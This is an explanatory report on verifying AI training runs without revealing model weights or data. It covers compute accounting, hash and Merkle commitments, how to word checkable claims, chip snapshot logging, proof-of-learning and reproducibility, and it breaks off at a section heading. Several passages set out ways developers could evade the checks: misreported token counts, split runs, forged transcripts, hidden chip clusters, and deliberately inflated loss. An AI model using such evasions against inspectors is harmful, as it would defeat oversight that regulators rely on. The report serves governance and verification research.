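# Verifying properties of AI training runs without revealing model weights or data

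## What an inspector needs to know and what a developer keeps secret

Verifying an AI training run means checking a developer's claims about how it trained a model, while the developer keeps the model, the training data and the methods secret. The developer, a company or a government, has to show that a claim is true. The inspector, who may be a regulator, an auditor or a rival state, checks it. Cryptographers call them the prover and the verifier.

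*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta used 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train its language model Llama 3.1 405B, and it describes the model in unusual detail. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform, and it is the usual unit for the size of a training run. A more secretive developer would report only the FLOP count. A regulator with a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or a government that has agreed on a ceiling with a rival, would then have no way to check that figure.

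### What happens in a training run

A language model is a long list of numbers, the weights, plus fixed arithmetic that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Training starts from nearly random weights. Software splits the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words, about four characters each for Llama's English text) and groups them into batches. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch through the model and measure how badly it predicted each next token. In the backward pass, they calculate which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. The optimizer, a rule for turning those directions into changes, then updates all the weights, and the process repeats with the next batch.

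The system periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. Developers do this because large runs crash. The Llama Team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. A run therefore produces a series of intermediate states even if nobody plans to inspect it.

Meta trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Batches began at 4 million tokens and later grew to 8 million and then 16 million, which works out to roughly 1.15 million updates.

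The size of such a run follows from two numbers. In the forward pass each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4. With N for the number of weights (also called parameters) and D for the number of tokens:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Pre-training Llama took roughly 3.8×10^25 FLOP, calculated as 6 × (4.05×10^11 parameters) × (1.56×10^13 tokens). This estimate excludes the later rounds of training that turned the model into an assistant.

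The shortcut leaves out part of the arithmetic a model uses to relate distant words to each other, and that part grows with the length of the texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the shortcut with a fuller count for this same model. The fuller count came to 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them N is the number of weights active on each token, as in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

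An inspector can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of that peak they actually reached. Llama's chips each managed about 400 trillion FLOP per second when all 16,384 were working. At that rate, 3.8×10^25 FLOP takes 67 days. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation, partly because the number of chips and the length of the run reveal less than the architecture and the size of the dataset. Many developers keep N and D secret.

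### What the developer hides

Because Meta published the weights and much of the recipe, Llama is a convenient inventory of what a closed developer would be protecting.

| Secret | In Llama 3.1 405B | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 15.6 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes |
| Weights | 405 billion numbers, two bytes each | 810 gigabytes |
| Training recipe | learning rates, batch sizes, schedule | a page or two |
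| Architecture | 126 layers, 128 attention heads and so on | a few lines |
| Data mixture | 50% general knowledge, 25% maths and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual | four numbers |
| One design choice | strip markdown formatting from web pages | one bit |

The weights are the product, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for monitoring training, points out that such copying can go undetected. The short entries are valuable because they were expensive to find but are easy to copy. To choose the four percentages in its data mixture, Meta trained several small models on each candidate mix, used them to predict how a large model would perform, and then trained a larger model to confirm the choice. A competitor who knew the percentages would not need to repeat these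 experiments.

Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that governments fear rivals will find exploitable weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear exposing the insights behind their competitive lead. The inspector may also need to keep its tests secret. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a developer who sees the test in advance can train the model to pass it.

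Large secrets are easier to protect than small ones. If an inspection team may carry out one printed page of 3,000 characters per visit, it would need about 270 million visits to remove the weights. Leaks can be measured in bits, and a single bit, a yes or no, is enough to reveal the markdown decision. A check with verdict-only output, which releases only pass or fail, therefore keeps the weights safe but can still reveal a design choice if the inspector chooses what the check tests.

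### Fixing hidden data in place

An inspector who cannot see the data can at least make sure that nobody swaps it later by using a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always produces the same string, changing one comma produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string.

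A developer can hash the final weights and give the inspector the 32-byte hash, called a commitment, while keeping the 810 gigabytes of weights secret. If the developer later brings a file of weights to an inspection, the inspector hashes it and compares the two hashes. They will not match if the developer has substituted a different file.

A hash alone doesn't hide a secret that is easy to guess. If the developer commits to the sentence "we strip markdown" by hashing it, the inspector can hash that sentence and its opposite and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the sentence before hashing and reveals the number only when opening the commitment.

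For a large dataset a single hash is awkward, since checking one item would mean handing over everything. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, solves this. Here it is for four batches of training data, A to D, with H for the hash function:

```
              root = H(P, Q)
             /              \
      P = H(a, b)        Q = H(c, d)
       /       \          /       \
  a = H(A)  b = H(B)  c = H(C)  d = H(D)
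```

The developer publishes only the root. Months later the inspector asks for batch C. The developer hands over C and two hashes, d and P. The inspector hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get Q, combines P with Q, and checks that the result equals the published root. Batches A, B and D stay hidden, since each has a random number mixed in, as before. Even with 1.15 million batches, the developer would have to supply only 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, to open any one of them.

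The hash tree cannot show that the weights came from the committed data. A developer could commit to a million harmless batches and train on others. To address this, Shavit proposes using a training transcript, a record complete enough to replay the run, and chips that log occasional snapshots of the weights they hold. The inspector can then test whether training from the transcript leads to those snapshots.

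### What a good check has to achieve

Cryptographers first ask for completeness, meaning that a developer who tells the truth and follows the procedure passes. This is difficult to achieve for AI. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on verifying AI development, notes that graphics chips can give different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. An honest developer who repeats a piece of training may therefore not match the record to the last digit. An inspector who demands an exact match will fail honest developers, but dishonest developers can exploit any margin the inspector allows.

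Soundness means that a false claim passes only with a stated, tiny probability. That probability depends on what the developer faked, so a soundness figure means little unless it specifies the false claim it covers. If a developer faked 1 percent of the updates in a run and the inspector repeats 500 updates chosen at random, the chance that all 500 are genuine is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. If the developer faked a single update out of 1.15 million, the same check misses it more than 99.9 percent of the time.

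A check is zero-knowledge if the inspector learns only that the claim is true. Formally, an inspector who knew only that the claim was true could have generated everything they saw during the check without the developer's help, so the check taught them nothing else.

Even when a proof reveals nothing beyond the claim it proves, the claim itself can reveal a secret. If a developer proves that a run used exactly 3.8×10^25 FLOP, anyone who knows the number of weights can estimate the number of training tokens. The developer would reveal less by proving only that the run stayed below some round figure.

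Some of these properties are easy to achieve without the others. If a developer hands over every file, the inspector can catch any lie, but the developer has no secrets left. A check that every developer passes, whatever they did, reveals nothing and is useless to the inspector. It is hard to achieve all of the properties using a practical amount of resources when the computation has 10^25 steps.

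### Who checks today

At present, regulators rely mostly on developers to report their own training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that much. Developers of such models have extra duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission and supply evidence within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The evidence consists of the developer's own compute estimate, which should be accurate to within 30 percent, and an account of the method used, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission can ask for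 technical documentation and would enforce the rules with fines from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

A dishonest developer with a model like Llama could report 4 trillion training tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. The formula would then give 9.7×10^24, just under the threshold. The developer could also report 17 days of chip time instead of 67, so that the two compute estimates match. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare these estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, but here there would be no gap. They acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures cannot detect fraudulent reports, and that direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

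Regulators can get some evidence from outside the developer. They could ask cloud companies for usage records, though that helps little when the developer owns the machines, as Meta did. They could estimate the size of a training run from the model's performance, but a strong result may also come from a better method. This evidence may be enough when a regulator can fine the company and its employees might disclose what it did.

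Demand for verification has grown among rival AI developers. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the frontier deliberately (Fortune, 2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the obstacle, which is that no lab can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Verification would change that choice by letting a lab see whether its competitors were slowing down too.

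Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go much further and propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of training. They make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. Shavit describes the opponent a verification system faces as a "covert adversary", who may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if they can still appear compliant.

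Several methods could serve, and they differ in whom one has to trust. Opinions on readiness differ too. Harack thinks that existing chip security is probably good enough to begin with for commercial models, though not against a great power that tries hard to break it. *AViD Workshop 2026* is more cautious about size: current versions typically do not suit large-scale training, and many of the other approaches are not ready to deploy at scale either. The main candidates are these:

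- The two sides agree on a checking program and run it on the secret files in a neutral facility, a computing site that both have inspected and trust, where it can also repeat parts of the training, an option that MIRI's *Summary* of verification mechanisms includes.
- Chips with an enclave, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, sign a statement of which code they are running.
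- The developer produces a zero-knowledge proof that the training steps followed the declared rules, so that the inspector relies on mathematics instead of on a chip maker or a building.
- In secure multiparty computation the parties work out the answer together without showing each other their inputs, and homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that stays encrypted throughout.
- Statistical tests look for traces of particular data in the finished model, for instance whether it predicts a given text better than it should if it had never seen it.

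## Stating a claim that can be checked

"No model above 10^25 FLOP" is a rule that a lawyer can read but a computer cannot run. Before anyone can check it, the two sides have to agree on which model it covers, what arithmetic counts and where the counting starts. What they end up with is a short program. Some of its inputs are public and the rest stay with the developer. For a cap on run size it might look like this, where R is the published commitment to the training transcript and W is the published hash of the final weights:

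```
check(transcript, weights):
    if hash(transcript) ≠ R:  return NO
    if hash(weights) ≠ W:     return NO
    total = 0
    for each update in transcript:
        total = total + 6 × N × tokens in this update
    if total > 10^25:  return NO
    return YES
```

A developer could pass the program's check by submitting the transcript of a small run with the weights from a large one. So the inspector also needs evidence that the training in the transcript produced the submitted weights, for example by rerunning part of the declared training, which is called recomputation.

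A rule might restrict things other than run size, and each needs its own wording. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that an agreement could also cover training data and training algorithms. AI companies have since proposed limits on measured capability.

### Run size

> Training the weights with hash W took at most 10^25 FLOP, counting every update, from random starting weights onward, in every run that led to them.

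The evidence is the number of weights, the number of tokens and a transcript that starts from random weights. If the claim omitted "from random starting weights", a developer could train a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, save a checkpoint, and start a "new" run from it with another 9×10^24 FLOP. Each run would comply with the limit, but the model would have been trained with 1.8×10^25 FLOP in total.

The same wording also determines how to count fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens takes about 2.4×10^22 FLOP. If the count starts from random weights, the total is 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so a hospital that fine-tunes Llama on its own notes would exceed the cap. A regulator who doesn't want that can set a separate, smaller cap on added training. The claim then has to identify the parent model by its hash, or the developer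 can present its own half-finished run as someone else's model.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, is harder to count. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens and trains a model with 8 billion weights on them:

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 4.8×10^22 |
| The above, plus writing the text | 8.6×10^23 |
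| The above, plus training the large model | 3.9×10^25 |

The largest count is 800 times the smallest, and only the largest exceeds the cap. Checking it also requires the most evidence, because the inspector has to know where the training text came from. If the developer bought text generated by a rival's model, the developer may not know how much compute the rival used.

Failed runs make computation hard to count even when the developer is honest. After a crash, training resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats the lost updates. The chips' logs include the repeated work but the 6 × N × D formula does not, so a run near the cap can pass by one count and fail by the other. Excluding discarded work, though it seems fair, would let a developer run a hundred experiments, call them failures and use what it learned in one efficient final run. Counts tied to a single model handle failed runs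 poorly, and a count of all the computation on the company's chips handles them better.

Even a well-worded compute cap may be set at the wrong level. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, in many cases far less.

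### Training procedure

A rule might forbid reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model makes attempts at a task, a grader scores them and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that leaning on this stage may carry a greater risk of models departing from what people intend, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). "We did no reinforcement learning" is a poor claim, since no program can recognise everything that deserves the name. It is easier to check each update against the one procedure that the rule allows:

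> Every update between the random starting weights and the weights with hash W came from program P, which trains only by next-token prediction on the dataset with root D.

The evidence consists of P's code, the transcript and a way to confirm that the updates followed P. The developer can still hide its learning rates and batch sizes if P's public code reads them from a committed file.

A developer can get around the rule by having a model write a hundred answers to each problem, keeping the ones a grader scored highest, and training on those by ordinary next-token prediction. Every update follows P, but the effect is much like that of the forbidden stage. To close this loophole, the rule must also restrict text that a model wrote and a grader selected, so the claim has to cover the data as well as the procedure.

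### Data included and data excluded

Suppose a rule requires training on a certain set of examples in which an assistant declines to help build weapons.

> Every item in the collection with root C appears in at least one batch of the transcript that led to the weights with hash W.

For each item, the developer opens one batch of its Merkle tree. The word "appears" is too loose, because a developer can put the examples in a batch with the learning rate set to zero, so that they change nothing, or use them early and remove their effect with later training. A tighter wording would specify how often the items must appear, how late in the run and at what minimum learning rate.

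Exclusion is much more work:

> No passage of 50 consecutive words in any batch of the transcript also occurs in the collection with root B.

Opening one batch can prove that the training data contains an item, but to prove that the item is absent, the program has to check every token, which means 15.6 trillion for a model like Llama. Spot checks are poor evidence of absence because a random sample of batches will almost always miss a single forbidden one.

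The definition of a match matters as much as the search. The 50-word test misses paraphrases, translations, and text generated by another model trained on the forbidden material. A five-word limit would catch more paraphrases, but it would also flag every contract that contains "the parties agree as follows". Statistical tests on the finished model can provide separate evidence about both kinds of data claim.

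### Measured capability

> The model with weights hash W scores below s on test T, when program P gives the test.

The evidence for a claim about a model's test score is the weights, the test and the testing program. If the rule doesn't specify the testing program, the developer can allow the model only one attempt and no tools, and report a low score even though the model does far better in normal use.

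A current proposal shows how much a checkable claim has to specify. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

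Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Take a text of T tokens and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, so a limit on capability is a minimum loss. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Taking 0.70 purely as an example, a first attempt at the claim would be:

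> The base model with weights hash W has a loss of at least 0.70 on the text with root T.

"Base model" means the model after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. The inspector has to confirm that the company developed the model it uses from these weights, and that they don't belong to a weaker archived model.

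Loss per token is also hard to compare across models. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix that, but the result would still depend on the choice of text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, report that OpenAI measured its models on held-out text from its own codebase. They found that this loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, a measurement error of 0.01 equals more than three weeks of progress.

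In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks in a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't reflect the ability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability scale, 凤凰网科技 reports, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. The second is that a lab could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. The third is that a cap on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

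The evidence for the first objection is good, and it doesn't come only from OpenAI's models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same holds for the leading labs, but if it does, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

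The second objection matters most to an inspector. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, yet it would do terribly at predicting ordinary text. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of e^−100, its average loss rises by 0.1, as much as almost eight months of progress at the recent rate would lower it. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit alongside other policies, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Only overall ability looks easy to check with a program that gives a yes or no answer.

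In a private check of the perplexity claim, the developer would hide the weights and preferably the exact loss, since Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Outputting only the verdict would keep the loss private. The inspector would hide the text, because under this limit the developer wants a bad score and could train the model to do badly on those passages. The developer should therefore commit to the weights before the inspector chooses the text. This order does not protect against the missing Z, which works on any text.

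### Runs that nobody declared

All of these claims concern a run that the developer has declared. A program can check the claim "This run stayed under the cap" by reading that run's committed transcript in full. Checking "No other run took place" would require accounting for every chip the developer could have used, including chips at sites the inspector doesn't know about. Even a perfect proof of the first claim is no evidence for the second, because the developer could be conducting a large undeclared run elsewhere.

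The hidden run wouldn't need a giant data centre. At the speed Meta reached, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 800 H100s running for a year. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly a megawatt. Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations. They think inspectors could estimate a site's computing from its electricity use, but that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. A government could also hide the site underground or inside a power plant.

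To close the gap, the inspector needs a count of all chips and an account of their hours:

number of chips × hours in the period = declared work + idle time + unexplained hours

The number of chips cannot come from the developer's own records. In *Part III* of a study of chips with built-in guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres to guard against secret manufacture and stockpiles of legal chips in unregistered buildings. They accept that small amounts of computing would escape, but think this would probably not prevent control of the most powerful models. Whether 800 chips is a small amount depends on the cap.

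### Accounting for every chip-hour

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). The auditors would have to establish that the computing they can see matches the reported division, and that the company has no other computing hidden from them. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs this verification, even one that isn't about computing, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors.

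*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report what share of its computing goes to making AI more capable. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type and owner or account, and adds details such as the code and datasets for research jobs. It converts the hours to a common unit, because an hour on a new chip does more work than one on an old chip. It then sorts the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, estimates idle time and publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's illustration, work on capabilities takes 66 percent of computing at a company that isn't slowing down and 20 percent at one that is.

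This avoids much of the trouble with counting. Experiments, writing training data and training itself all go in the capabilities share, so nobody has to decide which model a failed run belonged to. The difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition of it, and they worry particularly about companies that misclassify it or do it on someone else's chips. The log would also contain much of what a developer wants to hide, so either the developer has to trust the auditor or the auditor has to check the log by one of the private methods.

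Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish 66 percent from 20 percent, but far too large for checking a cap on single runs. A company with 500,000 H100s has 4.4 billion chip-hours a year, and if the error were 6 percent of those hours, the unexplained hours would be enough for ten runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

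## Recording a training run so that it can be checked later

Recomputation can link a training transcript to the submitted weights. But the developer has to prepare before the run begins, because nobody can work out from a finished model which batch was used at, say, step 600,000 or what the weights were at that point.

For a run like Llama 3.1 405B, with 1.15 million updates and a checkpoint every 100 updates, the procedure would go like this:

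1. Before training starts, the developer commits to the code, the settings, the batches in order (as a Merkle tree) and the random seed that generates the starting weights.
2. Every 100 updates, the developer saves a checkpoint, hashes it and sends the hash to the inspector straight away. At Llama's speed this happens about every eight minutes. The finished run has 11,500 segments, each with a committed checkpoint at both ends.
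3. The inspector picks some segments at random.
4. The developer takes the opening checkpoint and the 100 batches of each picked segment to a neutral facility, which hashes them to make sure they match the commitments.
5. The facility repeats the 100 updates and compares its weights with the checkpoint that closes the segment.

The inspector must pick the segments after the developer makes the commitments, because a developer who knew the picks in advance could train those segments properly and invent the rest. The inspector should also always check that the first segment begins with the weights that the seed generates and that the last segment ends with the declared final weights.

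Storage is the main burden on the developer. With four bytes per number, the weights and optimizer state of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 4.9 terabytes, so 11,500 checkpoints would fill 56 petabytes. The developer could keep all the hashes but only every twentieth checkpoint, and retrain from the nearest earlier one when the inspector asks for a checkpoint that is missing. That would cut storage to 2.8 petabytes. If the inspector picked 60 checkpoints, the developer would have to repeat about 5 percent of the run, and the method works only if retraining gives exactly the same numbers. Hashing is a much smaller burden. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system for settling disputes over outsourced training, took about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor.

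### Shavit's scheme and the logs on the chips

Most of this procedure comes from Shavit, who added a source of evidence that the developer doesn't control. In his design, each AI chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) interrupts the chip's work at random moments and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The firmware also keeps a hash of the copy where the developer cannot alter it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load fake weights just before each copy.

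A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot holds only a slice of it. That slice still contains at least millions of numbers, and Shavit thinks it would plausibly be very hard for a developer to construct a second legitimate run that produces the same numbers. An inspector later takes a random sample of chips, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer must supply a hashed transcript that accounts for it. A cluster that both sides trust then reruns segments of that transcript and reports only whether they passed.

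The number of chips to inspect depends on how likely one chip is to hold evidence. Shavit's example counts only the 10^25 FLOP that a run performs after reaching the legal limit, because earlier snapshots don't show a violation. That extra training would take 314 H100s a year at peak speed, or 0.31 percent of the chips of a developer that owns 100,000. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of the chips used would log at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip would then have a 0.0031 × 0.95, or about 0.3 percent, chance of holding evidence, and 771 inspections a year would find such a chip with 90 percent probability. At the lower speed Meta reached in practice, the run would need about 800 chips and would be easier to find.

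Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of this size in a world stock of ten million faster chips, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate excludes chips that lack the firmware and chips exempted for other work, such as climate modelling.

Shavit could not show that the transcripts would be trustworthy. A dishonest developer knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more computing power to forge a transcript than the run itself took. Shavit called the missing method "Proof-of-Training-Transcript" and left it as an open problem. Shavit suggested that developers commit to the data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will log, and that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

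### How many segments to repeat

If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector picks n at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With 5 percent false and 60 picks, that is 1 − 0.95^60, or 95 percent. The inspector has repeated only half a percent of the run. The number of picks for 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by f, so the cost rises quickly as f shrinks:

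| Share of false segments | Chance that 60 picks find one | Picks needed for 95% | Share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 45% | 299 | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 | 26% |

The inspector needs to check somewhat fewer segments than the last row shows if no segment is sampled twice. When only one of 11,500 segments is false, the inspector has to repeat 95 percent of the run to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

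This matters most for claims that forbidden data is absent, since a few documents fit easily into one segment. Hiding most of a run's computing requires falsifying far more, but the false part can be concentrated in one segment. If the record leaves out a long stretch of training, the weights may change more within one recorded segment than 100 updates could explain. Random picks would probably miss that segment, so the inspector should also pick the segments where the weights moved furthest. The developer would have to disclose those distances, which reveals something about the run, though much less than the weights do.

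### Forged records

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) relied on those large changes. Its scheme came before Shavit's and had a different purpose, which was to let a company prove that it had trained a model that somebody else copied. The company saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used for each update, along with hashes of the data and the settings. The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random. This test is sensitive enough that at least one layer failed it after an average of seven updates in one image classifier and a single update in another. The verifier then reruns the training that produced the largest changes in each pass through the data, and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved weights.

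Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computing as training the model. Later researchers refuted this by finding false proofs that take little computing to generate, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports. The paper lists protection against them among the field's unsolved problems. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) identify the margin of error as one weakness. Shavit notes that the attacks also got past the original rule for choosing which segments to repeat.

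The next designs made the check less predictable. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) also check randomly chosen segments of the training run and add a test based on memorisation. A model usually predicts a batch unusually well just after training on it, so a checkpoint that shows no such effect for its declared data is suspicious. Their combined procedure catches all the attacks published by then. Srivastava and colleagues object that it works only for supervised learning, where the training data supplies the right answers, and that the memorisation effect may not always appear.

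A procedure that catches the known attacks may fail against new ones. Requiring the repeated segment to match the record bit for bit is a more thorough remedy, because a forger can then no longer pass off a small discrepancy as noise. But this only works if an honest developer can reproduce the segment exactly.

### Why two honest runs differ

The order of additions matters because computers round after each one. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,004 again, so the total is also rounded to 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but their totals can also change with the order of additions.

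A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of threads running at the same time. In some programs, each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so small delays in reading memory change the order in which the parts are added. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of up to about 0.0005 in the gradients, the numbers the optimizer uses to change the weights, when the same backward pass was run ten times on one type of chip. Different chip models also divide the work differently because they have different numbers of processing units. With the same seed and software, Srivastava and colleagues got the same result every time on one type of chip but a different model on each of three types.

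The differences are tiny, but they accumulate because every update starts from the result of the last one. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier twice from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order. After one update, the two copies were almost identical. After 78,000 updates, the distance between them was 96 percent of the distance between two models trained independently. Switching on the software's standard "deterministic" setting reduced this to 57 percent for that classifier but did not reduce it for a larger one. An inspector who repeated the whole run and compared only the final weights would have learned very little.

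### Allowing a margin

The simplest way to handle the small errors that honest reruns produce is to compare short segments of the run and accept differences below a limit. Jia and colleagues set that limit above those errors and well below the distance between unrelated models. For their classifier, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, as developers usually do anyway, was frequent enough. The right limit depends on the chips, the model, the learning rate and the segment length, so the two sides have to measure it before the check.

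*TAO* (2025) offers a better-justified way to set the margin for a network's outputs. If a rerun differs from the original by more than honest reruns usually do, the two sides narrow the disagreement down to a single operation. They then calculate how much error rounding could have caused there and check whether the discrepancy is larger. This reduces how much a forger can alter undetected, compared with one limit for a whole segment, but doesn't eliminate it.

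### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues remove the margin without requiring both sides to use the same chip. The developer trains with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Adding numbers in a different order causes errors in the last few of the 64 bits, so the rounding nearly always removes them.

Rounding fails when a number lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit values. One chip may round up and the other down, and the two runs then diverge. The developer therefore records "up", "down" or "ignore" for each number in a log, which the auditor follows wherever a number lies close to the halfway point. With the log, three types of Nvidia chip produced exactly the same weights for a 23-million-parameter image classifier and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters.

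Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per update. The auditor needed only about 20 of the log entries for each update, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

This would be very hard to scale up. Each GPT-2 update covered only 512 tokens, so the log takes about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the log for Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would take more than 500 petabytes, and Llama's would be larger still because it has about ten times as many layers as GPT-2. A developer whose own chips give identical results on a rerun could avoid most of this by rerunning the segments picked for checking and writing the log only for those. It would still have to do the whole run at a higher precision than it otherwise needs, which is slower on AI chips.

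A dishonest developer could also choose how to round in a few close cases, because the auditor copies those roundings from the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these choices are too few to plant a specific backdoor in the model, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

### Fixing the order of addition

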